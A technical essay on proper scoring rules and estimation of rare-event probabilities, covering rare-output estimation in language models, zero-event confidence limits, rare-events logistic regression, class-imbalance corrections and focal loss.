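At α = 1.5, overestimating a small probability by a given factor incurs the same penalty as underestimating it by that factor. The exponential loss minimised by boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many simple classifiers, behaves this way near zero. Buja and colleagues translate that loss into a scoring rule for probabilities with a weight function proportional to (t(1 − t))^(−3/2), which is approximately proportional to t^(−3/2) when t is small.

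The Itakura-Saito loss, which originated in speech processing, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Near zero, dividing the excess log loss by p and swapping p and q gives exactly this formula, so the penalties for understating and overstating the probability are reversed relative to log loss.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it to compare methods for estimating how often a model does something very rare. They fed small language models random text of a specified kind and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. To get reference answers, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence of the token.

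Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura-Saito loss because it is proper and depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q. If an event has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is about 10⁻²⁰, but the Itakura-Saito loss is about 206. Under squared error, the most common tokens in the test would have determined the result.

They also tried the squared difference between ln p and ln q, which penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally but is not proper, and it ranked the methods in the same order. Impropriety could still matter a great deal when a forecaster is uncertain. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error in logarithms is 10⁻⁶, midway between them on a logarithmic scale. The expected Itakura-Saito loss is lowest at the overall chance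 of a catastrophe, about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which the 10⁻⁶ forecast understates 500-fold.

Wu and Hilton could compare estimates with known probabilities, but a developer training a model has only outcomes, which makes the Itakura-Saito loss hard to use. For a forecast of q, its weight function gives a loss of 1/q + ln q when the event happens and ln q when it does not. As q approaches zero, ln q falls without limit, so lowering the forecast can reduce the loss on each uneventful attempt by any amount. In 1,000 attempts without a catastrophe, lowering q from 0.001 to 0.000001 improves the total log loss by only about 1, but it improves the total Itakura-Saito loss by 6,908. A single catastrophe would then add nearly a million. The expected loss is still lowest at the true probability, but a developer would need an enormous number of attempts before the average loss was reliable. Buja and colleagues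 knew of no proposed rule that was unbounded below in this way.

Even when p is known, the loss is infinite if the estimate is zero. Some of Wu and Hilton's methods search for inputs that trigger the token, and return zero if they find none. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each method's estimates x to ax^c + b before scoring, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

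They propose a family of losses that needs no such correction, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. Its weight function is (t + ε)^(−α), so its excess loss is

B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from p to q

The small positive number ε keeps the weight finite at zero, so an estimate of zero has a finite loss. With α = 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, that loss is about 3,000 for an event with probability 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million for one with probability 10⁻⁵. As in the power family, α controls how heavily understatement is penalised relative to overstatement. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods and between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. At α = 4 and without ε, understating a probability tenfold is penalised 1,750 times as heavily as overstating it tenfold.

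The losses for many events can be combined by multiplying each by p^(α−2−γ) and taking the average. With γ = 0, an error by a given factor receives roughly the same penalty whether the event is rare or very rare. A positive γ gives the rarest events extra weight.

Parulekar and Liu then compared two methods that work on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing its output. The first, from Wu and Hilton's study, splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It tends to overestimate the rare event's probability. The second, which Parulekar and Liu introduce, reaches the rare event through a series of less rare stages and multiplies their probabilities. Its estimates centre more closely on the true probability but are more scattered and include some severe underestimates. The table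 shows the average losses with γ = 0.

| Language model | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Stages, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 2 | Stages, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

With the symmetric penalty, the staged method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. With the penalty that punishes understatement more, recombination did better on all three. The search methods had performed best in Wu and Hilton's study after the correction, but here they had the highest average losses in every comparison because so many of their estimates were zero.

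The staged method's lead at α = 1.5 is less certain than the table suggests. For a token with probability one in a billion, the reference answer is based on about four occurrences and has a standard error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable references, the staged method no longer consistently beat recombination. All the experiments also used tiny models and single tokens, which are very different from the harmful plans or commands that motivate the work.

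The averaging weights can also encourage understatement. Parulekar and Liu argue that multiplying by a power of p creates no incentive to misstate a probability, because the multiplier does not depend on the estimate. This is correct if the estimator knows p. But if p is equally likely to be 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹, then at α = 1.5 and γ = 0 the multiplier is a thousand times larger for 10⁻⁹ than for 10⁻³. Ignoring the tiny shift ε, the estimate with the lowest expected score is then 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times smaller than the mean of the two probabilities. Squared error in logarithms encourages the same understatement. The multiplier is constant, and the incentive disappears, only when γ = α − 2, as it does for α = 2 and γ = 0.

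### The infinite penalty at zero

Log loss is infinite when an event happens after a forecast of zero. This is because acting on that forecast means forgoing every precaution, however cheap, and the weight function for log loss gives equal weight to each of the infinitely many factors of ten between the true probability and zero. The Brier score for the same mistake is 2, barely more than the 1.996 it assigns to a forecast of 0.001.

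Machete notes that several statisticians, including Gneiting and Raftery, have criticised the logarithmic score's severity. If a forecaster gives zero probability to an event that then happens, their average loss is infinite however good their other forecasts are, and the score cannot rank two forecasters who have both made this mistake. A zero may simply result from rounding or from a simulation with too few runs. Errors in the data can also have a large effect when the forecast is small but not zero. If a clerk records a successful change as a catastrophe, a forecast of 0.000001 incurs a loss of 13.8 nats, as much as the true forecast incurs on average over about 42 attempts.

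Machete defends log loss by pointing out that giving zero probability to something possible also goes against other statistical principles. Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for estimating a probability from a few observations, gives 1/(n + 2) for an event that has not happened in n attempts. After 1,000 changes without a catastrophe, that is about 0.001. This defence is strong for rare disasters, because estimates based only on observed frequencies would often be zero.

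A two-outcome rule can keep most of the severity of log loss but with a finite maximum penalty. One way is to score every forecast below some floor as if it were equal to the floor. This removes all the weight below the floor and leaves the rest unchanged, so the rule stays proper, though not strictly. With a floor of one in a million, the largest possible loss from a missed catastrophe is 13.8 nats. However, all forecasts below the floor receive the same score, so forecasters have no incentive to distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in a billion. Replacing the factor 1/t with 1/(t + ε), for a small ε, as in the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, keeps the rule strictly proper, but differences between forecasts far below ε have very little effect on the score.

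Someone has to decide how small a probability is worth getting right, and the cost of precautions offers a guide. If the cheapest available precaution costs a ten-thousandth of the loss it prevents, an operator doesn't need to distinguish between probabilities well below 0.0001. If the loss is so great that even a precaution costing a billionth of it would be worthwhile, the operator needs to distinguish between smaller probabilities than that.

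## What can a model learn about an outcome it has hardly ever seen?

A heavy penalty for understating a catastrophe has no effect on training until a catastrophe appears in the data. Suppose each server change has a 0.0001 probability of causing a catastrophe, and a developer has records of 1,000 changes. The chance that those records contain no catastrophe is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If they contain none, a forecast of zero gets the best score on them under every strictly proper rule.

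### After zero catastrophes

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has caused no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of the rule of three. After n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

The limit is the probability p at which n changes would have only a 5% chance of all passing without a catastrophe, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. After 1,000 changes without a catastrophe, the limit is 0.003, or 30 times the true probability in the example above. Lowering it to 0.0001 would take 30,000 changes without a catastrophe,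 and lowering it to one in a million would take three million.

The 3/n limit is a poor best guess, because most events that have never happened in n cases are rarer than that. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a resulting paradox in drug regulation. Guidance tells companies to use 3/n for some side effects that nobody saw in the trials, which can make those effects look more common than they are. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a best guess. This approximates the estimate that minimises the largest expected error. After 1,000 changes without the event, it gives 0.0004.

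The limit must be higher if it has to cover many kinds of event at once. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives the example of 58 new cancer cases among young Māori women in New Zealand. The cases included only 37 of the 75 types of cancer in the study, but the other 38 were still possible. A limit that holds for all k kinds at once is ln(k/0.05)/n, which is 0.0099 for 1,000 kinds of catastrophe and 1,000 changes. Painsky also derives a limit that does not depend on the number of kinds, which is useful when nobody can list them. For 1,000 changes, it is about 0.0078.

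### How many cases reveal an understatement

Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 0.001, and a developer compares two monitors that forecast only whether it will happen. One gives the correct probability and the other gives 0.000001. The standard error of the difference between their average scores measures how much that difference typically varies from sample to sample.

| | Log loss | Brier score |
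|---|---|---|
| Average extra loss of the understated forecast | 0.0059 | 0.000002 |
| Standard deviation of the difference on one change | 0.22 | 0.00013 |
| Changes needed for the average to equal one standard error | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Observed frequency below which the understated forecast scores better | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that the understated forecast scores better after 5,000 changes | 0.7% | 12% |

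A developer who wants a difference of two standard errors needs four times as many changes, about 5,500 under log loss and 16,000 under the Brier score. Log loss requires fewer because a single catastrophe outweighs about 6,900 uneventful changes, compared with about 2,000 under the Brier score. This advantage disappears in small samples. With 1,000 changes, both rules give the better score to the understated forecast if there was no catastrophe and to the correct one if there was at least one.

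Under both rules, the number of catastrophes matters far more than the number of records. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves a general version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that the next part describes. When events are very rare, the error in the model's coefficients is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events, however many uneventful cases the data contain. The same holds for a plain frequency. Estimating a small probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100 events, which means a million changes if the probability is 0.0001.

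### Bias from having few events

Logistic regression predicts a probability q from an input x through the log-odds:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + bx

Developers fit the intercept a and the slope b by minimising log loss, and there can be many inputs, each with its own slope. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, argued that this method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars. For a model with one input and a known slope, they approximate the average error in the intercept as

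(p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average probability of the event. When the event is rare, this is about −0.5 divided by the expected number of events. With ten expected events, the intercept is 0.05 too low on average, which lowers the odds by 5%. With two, it is 0.25 too low, which lowers them by 22%.

King and Zeng's correction first subtracts the estimated bias from the coefficients, then averages the forecast over the remaining uncertainty in the log-odds, which raises small probabilities. If the log-odds could be too high or too low by 1, a small probability could be about 2.7 times smaller or larger, and the average of those two values is about 1.5 times the original. King and Zeng approximate this second step by adding (0.5 − q)q(1 − q)v to the forecast q, where v is the variance of the estimated log-odds. When a forecast of 0.001 is based on a single catastrophe, v is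 about 1, and the forecast rises to about 0.0015. When it is based on ten, v is about 0.1, and the forecast rises only to 0.00105.

King and Zeng measured the effect in simulations. With 20,000 cases, of which 0.15% were events, the correction changed the relative risk (the ratio between the probabilities at a high and a low value of the input) by an average of 53.5 percentage points, which is about 7% of the true ratio of about 7.4. With 500 cases and 2.8% events, the change was about 18%. These errors are much smaller than the thousandfold understatement in the server example.

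*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) notes that when developers fit logistic regression by log loss alone, its average forecast on the training data exactly equals the observed frequency of events. The average forecast is therefore not too low, even though the intercept is. Both can be true because a logarithm exaggerates low values. Across many samples, the observed frequency of a rare event averages out to its true probability, but the logarithm of that frequency averages out to less than the logarithm of the true probability.

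King and Zeng's preferred correction therefore makes the average forecast too high. The excess reached 38.8% when Puhr and colleagues simulated 500 cases with a 5% event rate and ten irrelevant inputs. King and Zeng accepted some bias because their method had a smaller typical error in their own simulations, which used one input. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations with ten inputs, however, it had the largest typical error in almost every setting.

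A related method, Firth's penalty, adds a term to the training objective that favours forecasts near one half. In simple tables of counts, this amounts to adding half a case to each cell. Puhr and colleagues give an example with 5 events among 100 people without a risk factor and 1 event among 5 people with it. Ordinary logistic regression gives probabilities of 5% and 20%. Firth's penalty gives 5.5/101, or 5.4%, and 1.5/6, or 25%, so the average forecast is 11.6% too high. Puhr and colleagues correct this by shifting the intercept until the average forecast matches the observed frequency, a method that *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) also considers. But after 1,000 changes without a catastrophe, the observed frequency is zero, so the shift would remove the penalty's benefit, which is a forecast above zero. Without the shift, Firth's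 penalty gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.0005.

The penalty also keeps forecasts away from exactly zero and one. If every catastrophe in the data followed one command, ordinary logistic regression would keep pushing the probabilities towards those extremes without settling. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) simulated samples of 100 cases with a 1% event rate and found that the ordinary fit was often unstable. A forecast of zero from such a fit is produced by the fitting method and doesn't show that the event is impossible.

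A model's predictions can be correct on average but too low for some cases and too high for others. In simulations by Puhr and colleagues, almost every method understated small probabilities and overstated large ones. Ridge regression, which pulls the slopes towards zero, did the opposite. It usually had the smallest typical error, but a monitor that used it could understate the risk of the most dangerous commands.

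King and Zeng expected larger biases in models with many parameters, including neural networks, though they did not test any.

### The probability of everything unseen

The discussion so far assumes that the developer knows which catastrophe to look for. Systems can also fail in ways that nobody has recorded, and a model that estimates probabilities from observed frequencies gives those failures a probability of zero. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) defines the missing mass as the total probability of all outcomes absent from the data.

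I. J. Good, who published the logarithmic score, and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate the probability that the next observation will have an outcome not seen before. They developed it while working on the Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of past observations whose outcome appears exactly once. Suppose engineers sort 200 failed server changes by cause. Eight causes account for 188 of the failures, and 12 other causes appear once each. The estimated probability that the next failure will have a new cause is 12/200, or 6%.

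This works because each of the 200 failures can be treated as the next one observed after the other 199, and 12 of them have a cause that none of the others share. More formally, an outcome with probability p has probability p(1 − p)^(n−1) of being absent from n − 1 observations and then appearing in the next one. Summed over all outcomes, this is both the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations and the expected Good-Turing estimate after n.

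The estimate is less reliable for small probabilities. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n for n failures. With 200 failures, the typical error could therefore be as large as 5.5 percentage points, nearly the size of the estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the missing mass for every distribution. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples but have missing masses in the ratio 7 to 5.

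Good-Turing estimates the missing mass well in relative terms when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many rare outcomes together hold a substantial share of the probability. The server example has only three outcomes, so it lacks such a tail. If its records contain hundreds of successes and routine failures but no catastrophe, no outcome appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. Even a good estimate of the missing mass doesn't show how much of it is harmful.

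In many texts, word frequencies have a heavy tail, with the frequency of the kth most common word roughly proportional to 1/k^α, where α is close to 1. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) use a classical result to show that the share of words seen exactly once in m words of training data then shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). Because more data keeps bringing in new rare words, this share can fall slowly. Ten times as much data cuts it by just over half for a collection of programming solutions (α = 1.5), but by only about a fifth for a collection of stories (α = 1.114).

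Cao and colleagues then tested models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's log loss on human text with the entropy of its own output, which measures how unpredictable that output is. The two should be equal, but the output of models not yet tuned to follow instructions was too unpredictable, and became more so as the text grew longer. Larger models were only slightly better on ordinary text and moderately better on code, much as the calculation about rare words would suggest. Cao and colleagues explain the excess unpredictability by saying that a model occasionally produces a word it has hardly seen, and the unfamiliar context derails the text that follows.

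Excess entropy suggests, if anything, too much variety, so it is not evidence that language models understate rare words. But it is an average over whole texts, so the probability of a particular harmful phrase could still be far too low. The usual remedy does understate rare words, because developers often exclude the least likely words when a model generates text. This makes the text more coherent, but it raises log loss and gives the excluded words a probability of zero.

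### Adding information from elsewhere

When the data contain too few catastrophes, a better forecast needs information from another source. The simplest way to add it is a prior, which can take the form of imaginary past cases. If the prior is equivalent to a catastrophes in m changes, and the developer then observes k catastrophes in n changes, the forecast is

(k + a) / (n + m)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary changes, one of them catastrophic, to the observed record. A developer might instead start from one catastrophe in 5,000 changes at similar companies, or from an engineer's confident estimate, equivalent to one catastrophe in a million changes.

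| Prior | After 0 catastrophes in 1,000 changes | After 10 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.00017 | 0.00073 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 |

When the data contain no catastrophes, the forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand, almost entirely because of their priors. When the data contain ten, the first two forecasts are close together, but the third is still about 90 times too low because the million imaginary changes in its prior outweigh the 10,000 real ones.

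A common form of smoothing adds one imaginary case to every possible outcome, so its estimates also depend on how someone lists the outcomes. After 1,000 changes without a catastrophe, the three-outcome list gives catastrophe a probability of 1/1,003. Splitting catastrophe into ten kinds raises its total to 10/1,012, about ten times as much, with the same data. With 50,000 possible outcomes and 1,000 observations, this method would give at least 96% of the probability to outcomes nobody has seen. Painsky notes that such methods perform poorly when the list is long compared with the sample.

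A prior can also lower a forecast unintentionally. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Melbourne, in which 77 of 4,799 blood samples tested positive. The estimated prevalence fell as analysts added variables such as postcode and age. Each prior looked weak, but their combined effect grew as variables were added, and the model attributed more of the positive results to test errors. Checking the model's prediction for the sample itself exposed the problem, because that prediction was also below the observed rate.

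Another approach is to deliberately collect data on catastrophes. In King and Zeng's data on wars, only 1,042 of 303,814 pairs of countries were at war. They recommend collecting every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can cut the cost of gathering data by up to 99%. Wang shows that dropping most of the cases without the event can leave accuracy unchanged, whereas duplicating the cases with it adds no information and can reduce accuracy.

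The developer then has to correct the model for the artificial mix. Suppose the training data contain 50 catastrophes and 50 ordinary changes when the true rate is 0.001. The odds of catastrophe in the training data are 999 times too high, so the developer subtracts ln 999 from the model's intercept. A forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.001, and one of 0.9 becomes about 0.009. The developer has to estimate the true rate from another source, and if that estimate is ten times too low, small forecasts will be about ten times too low.

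The two groups must also be comparable. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country, because the patients also differ in how readily they seek medical care. Similarly, if the catastrophes come from published incident reports and the ordinary changes come from one company's logs, a model may learn to recognise the companies instead of the danger.

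Simulation can produce examples of catastrophes that are missing from the records. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in the simulation, then gives each occurrence less weight to compensate, so a catastrophe made 100 times as likely counts as a hundredth of a case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

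The method requires correct weights and a simulation that can produce every relevant harmful outcome. Angell and colleagues can calculate the weights because a language model assigns a probability to each answer, but nobody has such exact probabilities for a company's servers. The results also depend on the choice of situations. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by orders of magnitude, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts.

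A model can learn about catastrophes from near-misses and other precursors, which are more common. A score that orders outcomes by severity could also use this data. Suppose data loss requires both a faulty command, which happens once in 100 changes, and a failed backup, which happens once in ten tests. If the two are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.001, and a developer can estimate both parts from a few hundred cases. But if whatever causes the faulty command also makes the backup fail half the time, the probability is 0.005. Caution can also distort the estimate, because combining upper limits for several probabilities compounds the pessimism, as Quigley and colleagues point out.

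Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful response. They track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more queries, then extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method works only if the pattern continues, so a new kind of user or a change to the model could make the forecast wrong.

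Experts may know things that none of these data contain, such as that the servers and their backups share a power supply. An operator can turn their judgement into a prior, as in the table above, but must decide how many imaginary cases it should count as. Experts may also overlook the same failure for the same reason, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. Checking their estimates against outcomes is slow, since it would take about 30,000 changes without a catastrophe to support a claim that the probability is below 0.0001. Operators can score experts sooner on more common events, such as failed backups, but this assumes that skill in forecasting those events carries over to catastrophes.

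## Do trained classifiers and language models understate rare outcomes?

Trained models understate some rare outcomes, but measurements so far have not shown that the locality of log loss is the cause. Much of the understatement comes from too little data or training. Developers often modify log loss, and some of these changes make models overstate rare outcomes instead.

### Why a limited model neglects rare outcomes

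Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a million and a model puts it at one in a billion. By the formula in the section on small probabilities, this error raises the average log loss by only 0.000006 nats. Forecasting 50.17% for an outcome with a 50% probability raises it by the same amount. Because a network has limited parameters and training time, it can usually reduce its average loss more by improving its forecasts of common outcomes than of rare ones.

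Parulekar and Liu also blame averaging for language models behaving very badly on rare inputs. They point out that these failures may not stay rare, because attackers look for the inputs that cause them. Even without attackers, a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times in a billion runs.

Switching to the Brier score, a non-local rule, would reward correcting the error even less, because that score barely penalises understating a small probability.

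The argument applies to isolated outcomes. If 100,000 outcomes each had a probability of one in a million, they would together account for a tenth of all cases. Understating all of them a thousandfold would raise the average log loss by about 0.6 nats, an error large enough that training would correct it. A model should therefore learn what many rare outcomes have in common before it learns about any one of them. It may give a reasonable probability to a catastrophe that resembles ordinary failures, but far too low a probability to one that resembles nothing else in the data.

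### Rare sentences in language models

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, created an artificial language in which they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They trained a model with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

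The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, especially rarer ones. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off. To find out which sequences received too much probability instead, LeBrun and colleagues altered each test sentence with up to 30 random token swaps, deletions, insertions or replacements. The model they tested overestimated the probability of the resulting gibberish.

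Part of this result is guaranteed. For sentences drawn from the true distribution, the average of ln(true probability/model probability) is the excess log loss, which is positive for every imperfect model. Any imperfect model therefore understates the probabilities of its test sentences on average when errors are measured in logarithms, whatever scoring rule its developers used to train it. The link with rarity is not guaranteed, but sentence length may explain some of it. Longer sentences tend to be rarer, and errors on individual tokens multiply. A model that understates the probability of each token by 10% understates that of a 50-token sentence about 190-fold.

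After about five passes through the data, one model gave the training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, however rare they were, but it still understated the probabilities of test sentences. Log loss had therefore not prevented the model from learning the probabilities of rare sentences it had seen, and the remaining errors were in generalising to new ones.

Generalising is difficult here because observed frequencies are almost useless for estimating the probabilities of individual sentences. One sentence in the artificial language had a true probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. If it appeared once among a million training sentences, its observed frequency would be a trillion times too high. Every strictly proper rule rewards a model for matching the observed frequencies exactly, but a model that did so would give zero probability to new sentences.

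LeBrun and colleagues did not compare log loss with other rules, so their experiments don't show whether another rule would have done better. They also measured the probabilities of individual sentences. A model could understate the probability of each of a thousand descriptions of a server catastrophe, overstate the probability of others, and still give catastrophe roughly the right total probability.

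More recent measurements are mixed. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) studied models that generate networks, such as the structures of molecules, as text. A measure of missing probability was between 0.132 and 0.220 for rare patterns and at most 0.008 for more common ones. The models never generated some of the rare patterns, although a finite sample would miss a few by chance.

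*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with the words that people chose to complete sentences. The models gave words chosen by three people in four a probability of only about 0.25, but gave words chosen by one person in a hundred about the right probability on average. The understatement was largest in the middle of the scale. However, a one-in-a-hundred outcome is still more common than most catastrophes, and people completing sentences in an experiment may choose different words than the people who wrote a model's training text.

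Training for too long can also push small probabilities towards zero. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) trained GPT-style models on simulated choices with known probabilities. Overtraining made the models' predictions less accurate. In contexts where the data contained only one of two possible choices, the predictions became more extreme as training continued. This is the expected result of minimising any strictly proper rule on data that lack an outcome.

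### Classifiers with a rare class

A classifier can give accurate probabilities for a rare event without ever predicting it, although many engineers believe that classifiers neglect rare classes. If the event occurs in 1% of cases and no case has a risk above one half, a model with perfectly accurate probabilities will never predict the event at the usual threshold of 0.5, and it will be right 99% of the time.

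van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this with simulated patients whose true risks they knew. They trained logistic regression models on 2,500 or 5,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 30% were events. When events made up 1% of cases, models trained on the original data typically detected none of them at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to the event rate solved the problem without retraining.

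They also tried three popular ways to balance the data. Undersampling discards non-events until the classes are the same size, and oversampling duplicates events. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial events by interpolating between real ones. All three methods made the forecast probabilities much too high without making the models better at ranking patients by risk.

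The study's main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the forecast log-odds to make the average forecast correct. A negative intercept means the forecasts are too high. If events make up a share r of the original data, balancing the classes multiplies the odds of an event by (1 − r)/r, so the intercept should become about −ln((1 − r)/r). The table compares this prediction with the results for undersampling. All rows except the first use data from real patients. The ovarian cancer result is from van den Goorbergh and colleagues, and the others are from *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026).

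| Event | Share of events | Predicted intercept | Original data | After undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated event | 1% | −4.60 | −0.05 to 0.03 | −4.5 or lower |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 |
| Ovarian cancer | 19.2% | −1.44 | 0.06 | −1.50 |

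Without balancing, the average forecasts were close to correct. Balancing made the forecast odds too high by almost exactly the factor expected from the arithmetic, about 90 or more for the simulated events. In the ovarian cancer example, doctors would have done more harm than good by referring patients for treatment when a model trained on balanced data forecast a risk above 30%.

Andersen and colleagues tested several kinds of model on ten medical data sets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing almost never improved the ranking of patients, and it usually made the probabilities worse. One model, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, gave forecasts that were far too extreme even on the original data. Its calibration slope was 0.11, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean that low forecasts are too low and high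 forecasts too high. Log loss probably didn't cause this, since random forests usually choose their splits by Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the lowest possible expected Brier score.

These studies show that plain log loss does not make classifiers understate the probability of a rare class on average, at least when the class makes up 1% or more of the data. They provide much less evidence about events that happen once in a million cases.

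Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, would also miss errors at that level. It sorts forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in each. Forecasts of 0.001 and 0.000001 fall into the same bin, and replacing one with the other changes the result by less than 0.001. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), models trained on data in which 1.4% of cases were events had an average calibration error of 0.008. A model that gave every case a probability of zero would have scored 0.014, which also looks small.

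### Weighting the rare class

Instead of changing the data, a developer can multiply the loss on each catastrophe by a weight w. If the true probability is p, the expected loss of a forecast q is

−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p)

The forecast that minimizes the weighted loss therefore has odds that are too high by a factor of w, the weight on catastrophes. With a weight of 100, a true probability of 0.001 becomes a forecast of 0.091. Including each catastrophe 100 times in the data has the same effect, because the total loss is the same. In either case, dividing the forecast odds by 100 restores 0.001.

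Weighted log loss is local but not proper. As the first section showed, a strictly proper local rule for three or more outcomes must multiply −ln qᵢ by the same constant for every outcome.

With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, weighting and then correcting the odds leads to the same forecast as plain log loss. It can make a difference when a model is limited. The two steps together amount to a strictly proper two-outcome rule with the weight function

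w / (t(1 − t)(1 + (w − 1)t))

With w = 100, this is about 100 times the weight function of log loss when the threshold t is far below 0.01, and about the same when t is close to one. Training therefore penalizes the model more for failing to distinguish small risks from even smaller ones. For example, the excess loss for assigning a probability of one in a billion to a one-in-a-million outcome rises from 0.000006 to 0.0006 nats.

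Developers often don't recalibrate models after correcting for class imbalance. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and found that developers had made this correction in 41 but recalibrated only one of these. One suicide model used weights of 124/125 for people who died and 1/125 for everyone else. With those weights, a person with a risk of one in 125 would receive a forecast of one half. Developers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 models, so most would not have noticed such an error.

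Liu found that the simple correction repaired the forecasts after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because interpolation changes what the events look like as well as how common they are. Fitting a correction to separate data with the original event rate worked better, reducing the average calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, compared with 0.052 for models trained on the original data. Undersampling did the most damage in Liu's data set with 1.4% events, where it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Most of the increase came from the loss of data, since only about 50 training cases remained.

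### Focal loss

Focal loss is a popular alternative to log loss for data with rare classes. If the model gave a probability q to the outcome that happened, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ ln q

With γ = 0, this is log loss. A larger γ reduces the loss on examples the model already predicts well, so that the many easy examples do not dominate training. With γ = 2, an outcome the model gave a probability of 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its log loss.

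Focal loss is local, so for three or more outcomes it cannot be strictly proper unless γ = 0. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that it is not strictly proper for any γ above zero, and show how to recover the true probabilities. The method follows from the condition that pᵢ f′(qᵢ) has the same value for every outcome when the expected loss is lowest. For focal loss, this makes each pᵢ proportional to qᵢ/φ(qᵢ), where

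φ(q) = (1 − q)^γ − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) q ln q

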